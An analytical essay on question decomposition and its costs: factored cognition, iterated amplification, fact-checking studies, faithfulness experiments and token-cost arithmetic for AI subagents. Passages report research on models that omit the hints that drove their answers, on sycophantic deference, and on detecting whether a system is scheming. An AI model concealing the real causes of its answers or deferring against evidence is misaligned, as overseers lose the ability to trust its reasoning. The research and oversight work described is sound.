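# Whether Stating Intent Cancels the Savings of Decomposition

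## Splitting a question among answerers who do not see the whole

Decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, giving these to separate answerers, and combining their answers into an answer to the original. Managers do this when they assign parts of a project to their staff, and AI systems now do it when they start helper systems to look into parts of a task. The person or AI system that splits the question is the delegator, and one that answers a piece without seeing the whole problem is a subanswerer. Splitting saves work when the pieces are much smaller than the whole. But a subanswerer who does not know what an answer is for may return the wrong one, and explaining the purpose also takes work. According to one argument, this explanation takes about as much work as splitting the question saves.

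### Factored cognition, iterated amplification and HCH

The purest version of this setting comes from Ought, a non-profit that looked for ways to use machine learning for careful thinking. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a project to find out whether people can solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. It introduces the idea with a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes at a computer. She can answer many questions in that time, since she can look up facts, do sums and weigh a few considerations. She probably can't answer a question from a branch of physics she has never heard of, because the time will run out while she is still learning the basics. She is then given 100 assistants who are as capable and motivated as she is. Each also has only 15 minutes, but they work so fast that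 she sees their answers at once. Each assistant is then given 100 assistants, and so on down.

One layer of assistants adds 25 hours of thinking to her 15 minutes. A second layer brings the total to 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours. But nobody in the tree spends more than 15 minutes on anything, and most of the assistants never see the physics question.

Iterated amplification trains an AI model on such a tree without ever building the tree in full. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process in which a human expert takes a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, and gets an answer to it from the current model. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert answers the original question, and the model trains to produce that answer directly. The expert with several copies of the model does a little better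 than the model alone, so the model always has something slightly better to imitate. The improved model then answers the expert's subquestions, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the finished model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the expert would have answered.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this kind of decomposition. The definition is deliberately circular. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. This expands into an endless tree of copies of one person, each able to pass subquestions down. Nobody could run it, but researchers use it to think about what iterated amplification would approach with unlimited computing power.

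In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems rather than physics questions. One was finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program split up the questions in place of a human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, which was the result they wanted, but they note that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Two features of the set-up made the subanswerers' job easy. The answering model took in the whole network and reused that work for every subquestion, while the splitting component saw only questions and answers. And a subquestion like "what is the first point on the path from x to y?" has the same correct answer whatever the asker intends to do with it.

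### Why designs for overseeing AI want small checks

Interest in splitting questions this way comes from a problem of supervision, since training a system requires someone or something to score what it does. In Go a program can do the scoring, and for driving a car a human can judge well enough. Christiano and colleagues call a third group of tasks "beyond human scale", and their main example is designing a public transit system. No single person can take in enough of it to tell a good design from a bad one. Waiting to see how a design turns out takes about ten years for each new piece of data. A quicker measure, such as reported user satisfaction, is risky because a system trained hard on it may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

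A question too large for anyone to check can be split into smaller ones. Comparing two transit designs, for example, involves asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. A person can check that last piece. If people can check every piece, and every step that combines answers into a larger one, then many small checks might replace the single check of the whole that nobody can make.

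Ought (2020) tried this kind of checking on arguments about a text. Each argument was a small tree, with a claim at the top and subclaims or quotations underneath. A participant saw only one step of the tree and said how likely the claim was to be true, given what stood directly beneath it. In debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before picking a winner. Ought wanted to know whether judgments of single steps could add up to a correct verdict on the whole argument. Its short 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, gives the wider reason for working this way: when a model's reasoning is in explicit steps, people can supervise the steps rather than only the final result.

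Decomposition is still proposed for judgments that people are bad at checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as one remedy for AI agents that do safety research, where the end product is a judgment on whether the next AI system is safe to use. The judgment is split into subtasks that are easier to evaluate, humans check those, and the results are used to reach the overall judgment. This helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task, and the paper calls it an open question how far that holds for this kind of research. One of its sample subtasks is to say how relevant a certain experiment is for determining whether the next system is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That wording includes the purpose of the subtask. Without the purpose, the question would be "how relevant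 is this experiment?", which nobody could answer.

Working AI products have the same structure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a main agent start subagents for parts of a task, and these can start their own, so one request can grow into a tree of agents. A subagent normally starts without any record of the parent's conversation. The parent passes on only one piece of text, and Anthropic advises developers to include any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. Instead of relying on a written explanation, a developer can use a fork, which is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

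### The clinic's question

For example, a clinic might ask whether to move its older patients from drug A to drug B. The question splits easily into how well each drug works, what each costs, how B interacts with the patients' other medicines, and what side effects B has. One subquestion, "How often does B cause dizziness?", goes to someone who knows nothing about the clinic.

A competent person could answer this in ten minutes. She finds the main trial of B, sees that 6 in 100 participants reported dizziness, and sends back "6%". That is a good answer to the question as worded. But the clinic wants the number to help it prevent falls. Many of its older patients are frail and live alone, and someone who falls at home may lie there for hours before anyone comes.

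If she had known this, she would have looked for different data. The trial may have enrolled mostly healthy people in their fifties, and figures for frail people in their eighties would be more useful to the clinic, even from a smaller and messier study. A rate for a whole year also combines the first weeks on the new drug with the settled months that follow. If the dizziness is concentrated in those first weeks, the clinic needs to know, because that is when it would have to send someone round. These patients already take A, which may make them dizzy as well, so B's rate is of little use to the clinic unless it can be compared with A's. A count of people who nearly fainted on standing up would also be more useful than a count of everyone who ticked "dizziness" on a form.

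The brief is everything a subanswerer receives: the subquestion, its purpose, the acceptance criteria, and any facts or constraints. In the story so far, the brief was six words long and contained only the subquestion. The purpose is what the delegator will use the answer for, which here is to judge whether the change of drug would lead to more falls among frail people who live alone. The acceptance criteria are the conditions an answer must meet for the delegator to use it. The clinic might require a figure that covers people over 75, separates the first month from the rest, and compares B with A. The purpose and acceptance criteria together make up the intent, but a brief can contain one without the other. A subanswerer given only the criteria would fetch the right number and never learn that it had to do with falls. If she were given only the purpose, she would have to work out the criteria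 herself.

The last term is the overlap share, the fraction of the work of understanding the whole problem that a subanswerer must repeat to understand its brief. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist spent five hours understanding the whole problem: who the patients are, how they live, what else they take, and what the clinic can afford. If the person with the dizziness question must repeat two of those hours before her brief makes sense, the overlap share is 40%. A share of zero means she can start at once, while 100% means she must first understand everything the pharmacist understood. The share measures work, not the length of the brief. "Assume our usual frail patients" is short, but only someone who already knows those patients can follow it.

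### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the case against decomposition is short:

1. Subanswerers need the intent in order to answer well.
2. Stating enough of the intent means conveying most of the problem.
3. Delegator and subanswerers together pay that cost again for each subanswerer.
4. So the savings from splitting the question disappear.

The "6%" illustrates premise 1. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should hand tasks to one another and to people, makes "clarity of intent" part of its definition of good delegation. It also describes how an experienced person can misjudge what a less experienced one knows and so under-specify the request. The pharmacist who wrote the six words knew about the falls so well that she did not think to mention them.

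Premise 2 makes the strongest claim of the four, and the clinic example shows why someone might believe it. Suppose the pharmacist tries to specify how precise the dizziness figure has to be. If B works only slightly better than A, even a small rise in dizziness would rule it out, so she needs a figure precise enough to detect one. If B works far better, only a large rise would matter, and a rough figure is enough. The acceptance criteria for this subquestion therefore depend on how well the drugs work, which is another subquestion, and on how the clinic weighs a fall against the illness it is treating, which comes close to being the original question. Christiano and colleagues lend the premise some support when they discuss questions that come with a large body of material, such as a hundred-page design document. They say that in many settings almost all the work of answering lies in understanding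 that material.

The repetition in premise 3 arises because the subanswerers work in isolation. If the clinic gives eight subquestions to eight people, it can write its explanation once and copy it, but all eight still have to read and absorb it. In Ought's tree with two layers of assistants, an explanation that took ten minutes to absorb would take two thirds of everyone's time, or nearly 1,700 of the 2,500 hours.

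It is common ground that delegating adds work. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "delegation overhead" for the combined work of negotiating, drawing up the contract, verifying the result, and the delegator's own reasoning about these steps. They conclude that tasks below some level of complexity, those that are short, low in stakes and predictable, may not be worth delegating. The four-step argument applies to large tasks too. If a subanswerer needs most of the problem explained, the explanation grows with the problem, and a large question gains no more from splitting than a small one.

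"Savings" in the conclusion can mean a reduction in total work, which is what matters to a clinic with a fixed number of staff hours, or a lighter load on each answerer, which is what matters to the overseers of AI. Christiano and colleagues require only that collaboration help at all, however inefficiently. Ten copies of a model that together do 10% better than one copy would be enough to train on, so a tree could waste thousands of hours and still meet their requirement. But the argument also applies to the load on each answerer, because an assistant with 15 minutes will not get to the question if the brief takes an hour to understand.

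## What a subanswerer needs to know, and what it may be better not to know

The argument's first premise is that subanswerers need the intent to answer well. The six-word brief lacked several things at once, and these omissions caused different problems, so the "6%" makes this premise look more obvious than it is.

### Four things a brief can carry

Besides the subquestion, a brief can include the purpose, the acceptance criteria, background facts about the case, and constraints from other subanswerers' work. We can see what each one does by giving the person with the dizziness question everything except that one.

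Suppose first that she doesn't know the purpose of the question, so she can only do what the delegator thought of in advance. She knows the clinic wants a figure for people over 75, with the first month separate and a comparison with A. She finds no study that offers all of that and correctly reports that no suitable data exist. If she had known that the clinic was worried about falls, she could have looked for hospital records of broken hips among people taking each drug, which might have served the clinic better than any count of dizzy patients. She might also find a warning that B weakens the bones and leave it out because nobody asked about bones.

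If she knows the purpose but not the criteria, she may write a careful page concluding that dizziness on B is fairly common and usually mild. The page is on the right topic, but the clinic can't use it, because the clinic has to compare B with A and decide how many patients to visit in the first month.

With both of these but no background facts, she finds a good study that meets every condition. The study excluded people who take water tablets for high blood pressure, and most of the clinic's patients take them. The tablets can themselves make people dizzy when they stand up, so her answer is wrong for these patients. Someone checking the answer against the criteria would see no sign of the problem.

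The last omission is information about the other subanswerers' work. Suppose another subanswerer has priced B as an ordinary tablet, while the dizziness study used a slow-release version. Both answers are correct, but the clinic then combines the low price of one product with the mild side effects of another. Neither subanswerer could have caught this alone, and the pharmacist could not have specified the tablet in the original brief if nobody had chosen one yet.

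Premise 1 covers only intent, meaning the purpose and the criteria. Even a perfect statement of intent would not prevent the mistakes about water tablets and slow-release tablets. So the premise leaves out some of what a subanswerer may need, at least for a question like this one.

### Sufficient context, and questions that need no purpose

A brief gives sufficient context if the subanswerer can do as well from it as she would with the whole problem in view. This is a relative standard. If nobody has ever studied dizziness on B, her answer will be poor however much she knows about the clinic, and the brief can still be sufficient. A brief can also leave out nearly everything, provided that the missing material would not have improved the answer. (Information theory offers a way to measure the loss when it would have.)

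Some subquestions meet the standard with nothing added. "What is 48 times 37?" and "Is 1,777 prime?" are self-contained, meaning that someone who knows nothing of the larger question can answer them well. The wording of each allows only one correct answer (1,776 and yes), and that answer serves every purpose. But "How often does B cause dizziness?" has many correct answers, one for each group of patients and each way of counting, and which one to give depends on the purpose.

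Knowing the purpose can still save work on a self-contained question. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is almost certainly prime, while a proof takes longer. An engineer making an encryption key will usually accept the quick test, but a mathematician may want the proof. A subanswerer who doesn't know which of them is asking can satisfy both by supplying the proof, which takes her more time but doesn't make the answer worse.

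Premise 1 therefore doesn't hold for every subquestion. How often it does hold is an empirical question, and the closest large body of evidence is research on language.

### Making sentences stand alone

A sentence taken out of its text often stops making sense. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the fix as rewriting the sentence so that a reader can interpret it without context and it is true under exactly the same conditions as before. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" is rewritten to name the Croatia national football team and the FIFA World Cup.

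Twenty-eight annotators judged whether thousands of Wikipedia sentences could stand alone, and rewrote them where needed and possible. In the training data, they judged that 31% could already stand alone, 60% needed an edit, and 9% could not be fixed with small changes. One sentence they could not fix says that the metals' ratios are "even greater", which makes sense only after the preceding explanation of how much heat it takes to melt ice. The rewrites added little text, making sentences about 24% longer in the evaluation data, but annotators took four minutes on average to judge and rewrite each sentence.

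The material was also easy. Choi and colleagues chose their sentences so that simple edits would work for about 90% of them. In a pilot, they had found that news and fiction were much harder. Within Wikipedia, articles on medicine and mathematics were harder than those on popular history because they require more background knowledge, and the clinic's questions are similarly hard.

Their definition also doesn't require a rewritten sentence to keep what the speaker implied. Suppose Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, and Jon replies that their best result was reaching the 2018 final, where they lost. The rewrite must keep the facts about the final, but it can drop the implied "no", which was the reason Jon said it. A rewrite can therefore fully meet the definition and still lose the sentence's purpose entirely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking,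 raises the same worry about splitting claims into parts, and found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting will preserve even the truth of a claim.

Researchers have since tested how much context a small piece needs in work on fact-checking. To check a long text written by an AI model, a system splits it into short claims and compares each with a source. The checker is a subanswerer, and the claim is most of its brief. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) took 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The bare claims averaged 7.6 words, and the checker reached the right verdict from the right person's page 68.7% of the time. One way of adding context brought the average length to 9.9 words and the accuracy to 73.4%. Another added more context, bringing the length to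 15.6 words and the accuracy to 76.2%. The first two or so added words therefore raised accuracy by almost five points, and the next six by less than three.

Adding too much detail also does harm. If a claim about a medal includes the athlete's name, birthday and club, a source that confirms the medal may not support the whole claim because it doesn't mention her birthday. To see how often this could happen, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported the core of a claim but left out one of the added details. Needless additions turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% of cases with the sparing method and 9.6% with one that added details more freely. These rates are low for a single claim, but a biography can contain dozens of claims.

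Extra context can also blur what the question is. "He was a director" may become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and the checker has to decide whether to check the profession or the decade. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, found that adding context to the claims in a set of AI-written biographies raised the share judged true from 33% to 46%. They had no correct verdicts to compare with, so the rise shows how much the verdicts depend on context, not that they became more accurate. To reduce the confusion, they gave the checker the short claim and the context separately and told it to check only the claim. The share judged true then changed again, by between half a point and 17 points depending on how they had split the text. A brief that mixes the question with the background can cause the same confusion.

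Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, came closest to measuring sufficient context as defined above. They argue that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't say which court, but a checker will find the right one anyway. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but he was speaking about electric vehicles. A checker may find that he opposes regulation of something else and call the claim false. To test for this, they wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the results. Roughly 80% of the claims passed for each of the four systems they tested.

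These systems had already tried to supply the missing context, but in about one case in eight, the short claim and the full one still got different verdicts. In another 7% to 10%, both were judged true, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one. For example, a page about a man who designs buildings could support the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect", when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. In about 6% of cases, the short claim did better, because searching with it found evidence for the full claim that searching with the full claim missed.

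Splitting a claim isn't always worthwhile, even with good context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches details such as dates and places to each small fact as separate labelled items. With the model used for most of the paper's tests, this method scored 85.9 on a benchmark of short claims and two other splitting methods scored 83.6 and 81.1, but checking the claims whole scored 86.2. The benchmark supplied the evidence for each claim, which favours checking claims whole, since splitting might help more when the checker has to search for evidence.

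The largest losses come from decomposing by a fixed template. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had small open models look for evidence on each part. In ten of twelve comparisons this did worse than checking the claim directly, in one case by 27.6 percentage points. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim recovered 53% of the lost accuracy. This adds little reading when the whole is a single sentence, but it would add much more if the whole were the clinic's entire problem.

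Giving every part all the evidence does not solve the problem either. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the score by about six points on one dataset when each part had its own matched evidence. When all parts shared the evidence for the whole claim, that gain disappeared, and the score on another dataset fell by almost seven points. *VetScore* (2026), which examines answers to veterinary questions, reports milder effects from splitting. Only 11 of 120 split passages had problems, two of which were unresolved references, and the final scores changed little.

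These studies support the view that many subquestions need something added, often a few words. But the additions are mostly background facts, such as which person, year or country is meant. Every checker already has the same purpose, to find out whether the claim is true, and much the same criteria, so the studies are weaker evidence for premise 1 than they first appear. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), on claims about numbers, comes closest to a case of missing purpose. In it, splitting lowered accuracy mainly because some subquestions were about points that weren't central to the claim. The fault was in the choice of questions, before anyone had tried to answer them.

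### The case for telling less

Extra information can also mislead an answerer. If a clinic mentions in the brief that it has already ordered a year's supply of B, the person answering the dizziness question might search a little less thoroughly for evidence against B.

The best-known experiment on this isolated subanswerers on purpose. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect how the model actually reached its answer, so that people could use the reasoning to check the model. They call such reasoning faithful. They compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with an early Claude model. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another, seeing the original question and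 all its earlier work. In the third, called factored decomposition, the model wrote a list of subquestions, and a fresh context answered each one without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. The model got the answers back and could fill them into later subquestions, which it sent out the same way. When it had enough answers, it used the collected subquestions and answers to answer the original question.

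Two of the tests of faithfulness interfere with the model's reasoning. One cuts the reasoning short, and the other plants a mistake in it and lets the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. Another test adds a remark in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If the model then gives that answer without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out the real cause of the answer.

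| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one shared context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third columns, since both methods split the question but only one isolates the parts. Isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, but it also reduced the damage from a wrong suggestion by more than two thirds, which splitting alone did not do. With a misleading user, the isolated version would have been more accurate, at roughly 73% against 57%. The protection was incomplete, probably because the last step still includes the original question. It also depended on the kind of bias, and the three methods hardly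 differed when every example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer.

Some of the accuracy is lost because the model writes subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed this, and saw that the model sometimes sent the same subquestions again after getting no answer.

Newer models still have the problem that isolation was meant to solve. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when models trained to reason at length use a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. The rate depends on the hint and the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports about 75% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study found 39%. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), adding a user's personal preferences to questions about company finances also cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 87% to 49%. Labeling the preferences as unreliable raised it only to 65%.

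Being able to look things up doesn't remove the effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that use tools to check whether another agent has done its task. A single false note from an earlier screening, attributed to an authority, overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence. Some judges checked, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for it, or stopped checking at the first sign that the note was right. Light countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

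Some information has to be hidden from a subanswerer because models can fail to disregard it when told to. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) varied a person's race and gender in decisions such as loans and promotions. They measured how far each answer moved from the one the same model gave without those details. For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. It rose to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. Sending a version without the details to a fresh copy of the model guarantees that they can't influence the answer. Training the tendency away may have a drawback. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a change inside the model that made it less deferential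 to users also made it less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

These experiments mostly hid or added a suggested answer, an earlier verdict, a preference or a personal detail, none of which is a purpose in the sense used here. The clinic can say that it needs to know whether falls would increase without mentioning the year's supply of B. Radhakrishnan and colleagues withheld the whole original question along with the suggestion, so the 3.8 points they lost reflect hiding everything. A brief that gave the purpose but not the suggestion might have led to a smaller loss. Christian and Mazor's redacted prompts are closer to such a brief, since they keep the case and remove only the details that bias the decision. But when the models wrote such prompts themselves, they sometimes passed on the facts of the case and left out the question, as if the fresh copy could see the earlier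 conversation.

One small experiment varied whether a reviewer knew what the work was for. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, the model scored 28.6 when it had only the finished piece, 23.8 when it also had the original instructions, and 27.1 when it had the full history of how the piece came about. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from the first. The model missed most of the errors in every condition, so the experiment provides little evidence either way, though the instructions gave no visible help.

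Stating a subquestion's purpose without biasing the answer is sometimes hard. "We need to know whether falls would increase" hints that the clinic expects an increase. A delegator can word this more neutrally, but for a few subquestions any honest statement of the purpose will suggest which answer would be welcome.

### Parts that do not understand the whole

There is another reason, unrelated to accuracy, to tell subanswerers what their work is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, raised it against Christiano's proposal in 2018. Even if every member of a large tree of answerers is honest and well-meaning, the tree as a whole may not do good, because people can apply their good intentions only to things they understand.

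Yudkowsky compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Searle used it to argue that the system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky's point is that if the room can order a meal in Chinese, the person inside has no influence over which dish arrives. In the same way, decent people could carry out the steps of a computer program without being able to tell whether it was doing harm. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, since they wouldn't know when to do so.

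Yudkowsky's test case is a tree of agents who each work for a single day, starting with arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra by evening. He doubts that such a tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks, unless the agents were blindly running some larger intelligence that none of them understood. In that case, none of them could judge whether it was using the method for good or ill.

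Christiano replied that, in his view, systems go wrong because something in them is searching hard for the wrong result. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search, and then repeat the process. He said his case for safety had never been that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning, and he agreed that such parts could carry out a harmful search without knowing it, in which case the plan fails. He thought the remaining disagreement came from different views of how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

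Under this reply, the parts no longer have to see what the whole is doing, but someone has to make sure that the way they are combined adds nothing harmful, and that person needs to see more than one part. Yudkowsky's objection also requires much more than premise 1 does. One sentence stating the purpose is enough to direct the clinic's researcher to better data, but it would not let an agent who has just learned algebra judge a method built on calculus, because she would first have to learn calculus.

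## Counting the work saved against the work of explaining

Premise 3 is that the work of explaining must be repeated for every subanswerer, and step 4 is the conclusion that the savings disappear. Both are claims about quantities, so we can test them with simple arithmetic.

### Labour and elapsed time

Let U be the hours it takes to understand the whole problem, and V the hours of work that remain after that. One person working alone needs U + V hours.

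A delegator who splits the problem into n parts still has to understand it first, which takes U. Each brief takes w hours to write. Each subanswerer then spends fU hours understanding the brief, where f is the overlap share, and does an equal part of V. Finally, the delegator spends c hours combining the answers. The total labour is:

U + V + n(fU + w) + c

If the subanswerers all work at the same time, the clock counts their reading only once and divides the remaining work by n. The elapsed time is:

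U + nw + fU + V/n + c

The labour is always more than U + V, even if f is zero. Splitting therefore never reduces labour, as long as everyone works equally fast and hours grow in proportion to the work. This means there is no saving in labour for the explanation to use up, contrary to the four-step argument. Any gain has to be in elapsed time, cheaper workers, a lighter load on each answerer, easier checking, or being able to do the task at all.

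The table gives the hours for two problems that would each take one person 12 hours. There are five subanswerers, each brief takes 12 minutes to write (w = 0.2), and combining the answers takes an hour.

| | One person | Split, 10% overlap | Split, 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (U = 2, V = 10): labour | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Easy to understand: elapsed time | 12 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Hard to understand (U = 10, V = 2): labour | 12 | 19 | 64 |
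| Hard to understand: elapsed time | 12 | 13.4 | 22.4 |

With 100% overlap, the most extreme case of premise 2, splitting doubles the labour on the easy problem but still produces the answer four hours sooner. On the hard problem, splitting is slower at any overlap. It takes 12.4 hours even with no overlap, because only two hours of work can be shared out.

Splitting saves time when V(1 − 1/n) is greater than nw + fU + c. For a problem with six hours of understanding (U) and six of other work (V), splitting saves time if the overlap (f) is below about 47%. The result therefore depends on the overlap when U and V are similar in size, but not when one is much larger than the other.

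When the overlap is 100%, 12 minutes is probably too little time to write a brief, because the brief has to explain the whole problem. If each brief took an hour, the easy problem would take 12 hours to answer, and the saving would be gone. An hour of writing adds more to the elapsed time than an hour of reading, because one delegator writes five briefs in a row while five subanswerers read at once. But if the delegator spent an hour writing one shared explanation and then 12 minutes on each subquestion, the elapsed time would be nine hours.

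Adding subanswerers soon stops saving time. At 10% overlap, seven would finish the easy problem in about six hours, but twenty would need 7.7, because the delegator would spend four hours writing briefs. The parts also have to be similar in size. If one of the five parts took six of the ten hours, the elapsed time would rise from 6.2 hours to 10.2. If the subanswerers worked one after another, the elapsed time would be 15 hours, the same as the total labour. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) likewise warns developers that subagents run in sequence use the extra tokens of a multi-agent system without being any faster.

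*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same comparison to decide whether to split up a group of subtasks. It compares the estimated total for doing the subtasks one by one with the estimate for the slowest subtask plus two overheads, which are rediscovering what the delegating agent already knew and reconciling answers that don't fit together. The first overhead corresponds to fU here, and the second to part of c. The system splits the group only if the one-by-one total is at least 1.9 times the other estimate, which leaves room for bad estimates. The estimates are in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, because models are poor at predicting how long they will take. Across 59 subtasks, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens but only 0.16 for time.

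On nine writing and programming tasks, SquidAgent produced 38.1 words per second, compared with 17.2 for a single agent, at about the same quality as rated by another model. Its subagents start as forks, with a copy of the delegating agent's conversation. When Lin and colleagues removed this feature on four of the tasks, speed fell from 42.9 words per second to 30.9, so having to rediscover the context reduced speed by more than a quarter. That was still faster than the single agent, which averaged about 22 on those tasks. These tasks ask for a lot of text and code, like the easy problem in the table. But two other parallel systems in the comparison were slower on average than the single agent, and in one of SquidAgent's own tasks, writing four appendices full of cross-references was faster one at a time.

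### Cheaper workers and smaller loads

Splitting a problem can take more hours of work and still cost less if the subanswerers are paid less than the delegator. For the easy problem, splitting saves money at 10% overlap if subanswerers earn less than 73% of the delegator's hourly wage, and at 100% overlap if they earn less than 40%. For the hard problem, no wage is low enough, because the delegator would spend 12 hours just on understanding, briefing and combining.

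Price differences between AI models are much larger than this. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10, and output prices differ by the same factor of 40. At that ratio, five subanswerers running on Haiku could each repeat all the work of understanding the easy problem and add little to the bill. This assumes that Haiku can do the work in about as many tokens as Opus. The length of the brief also matters, because Haiku's price is five times higher for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

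The load on one subanswerer is fU + V/n. For the easy problem, this is 2.2 hours at 10% overlap and four hours at 100%, compared with 12 for a person working alone. For the hard problem at 100% overlap, it is 10.4 hours, so splitting barely reduces the load and would not meet a limit of four hours per person. The delegator's own load is also a problem, because the formula assumes that one person understands the whole problem. In Ought's tree of assistants nobody does, so the work of understanding must itself be split, and we can't tell from this arithmetic whether that is possible.

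Where the aim is to let people check an AI system's work, even doubled labour may be acceptable.

### When a model rereads everything at each step

An AI agent's costs grow faster than the amount of work it does. The agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a search, and each step is a separate call to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the entire record of the session with each one.

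Suppose each step adds k tokens to the record. After T steps the record is kT tokens long. The model rereads the earlier tokens at every step, so it has read about kT²/2 tokens in total, and doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

If n subagents share the steps equally, each takes T/n steps and starts with a brief of s tokens, which it also rereads at every step. Together they read sT + kT²/(2n) tokens. This is less than the single agent reads if:

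s < (kT/2)(1 − 1/n)

With 100 steps of 400 tokens, a single agent reads about 2 million tokens. Five subagents splitting those steps would read about 400,000, plus the brief at each of the 100 steps. They read less in total as long as the brief is shorter than 16,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 words), which is 40% of the whole record. Total work can therefore fall when an AI agent delegates, even with a long explanation in every brief.

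The result depends on the subagents together taking no more steps than the single agent would have. If each needed 40 steps instead of 20 because it had to rediscover what the parent had already found, the longest worthwhile brief would shrink from 16,000 tokens to about 2,000. The formula also leaves out what the parent reads while it plans the split and combines the answers.

### Stored prompts make rereading cheap

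Prompt caching avoids most of the cost of rereading. The provider stores the processed form of a prompt's opening, and a later request that begins with exactly the same text can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing a token for five minutes currently costs 125% of the normal input price. Reading it back costs 10% on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2.

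These prices help the single agent most, because it does the most rereading. The table applies them to the same 100 steps, with a 2,000-token brief for each of five subagents. It gives costs as the number of tokens, in thousands, that the same money would buy at the normal input price.

| Price of rereading a token | One agent | Five subagents | Saving from splitting | Longest brief that still saves |
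|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no caching) | 2,020 | 620 | 69% | 16,000 tokens |
| 10% | 248 | 120 | 52% | 10,200 tokens |
| 5% | 149 | 91 | 39% | 7,300 tokens |
| 2.5% | 100 | 77 | 23% | 4,600 tokens |

At the lowest rate, the longest brief worth writing is under 12% of the record's length, down from 40%. The amount of money saved is also much smaller, and including the cost of output, which is the same either way, would make the saving a smaller share of the bill.

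Caching can make the explanation cheaper too, if all the subagents receive the same one. The shared text has to come at the start of each brief and the subquestion at the end, since any difference in the opening prevents reuse. The cached copy becomes available only once the first response begins, so five requests sent at once would all be charged the full price. If the delegator starts one subagent slightly before the others, the longest worthwhile brief at the 2.5% rate rises from 4,600 tokens to about 10,700. The cache usually expires after five minutes, so a parent agent that waits longer than that for its subagents may have to pay to store its own record again.

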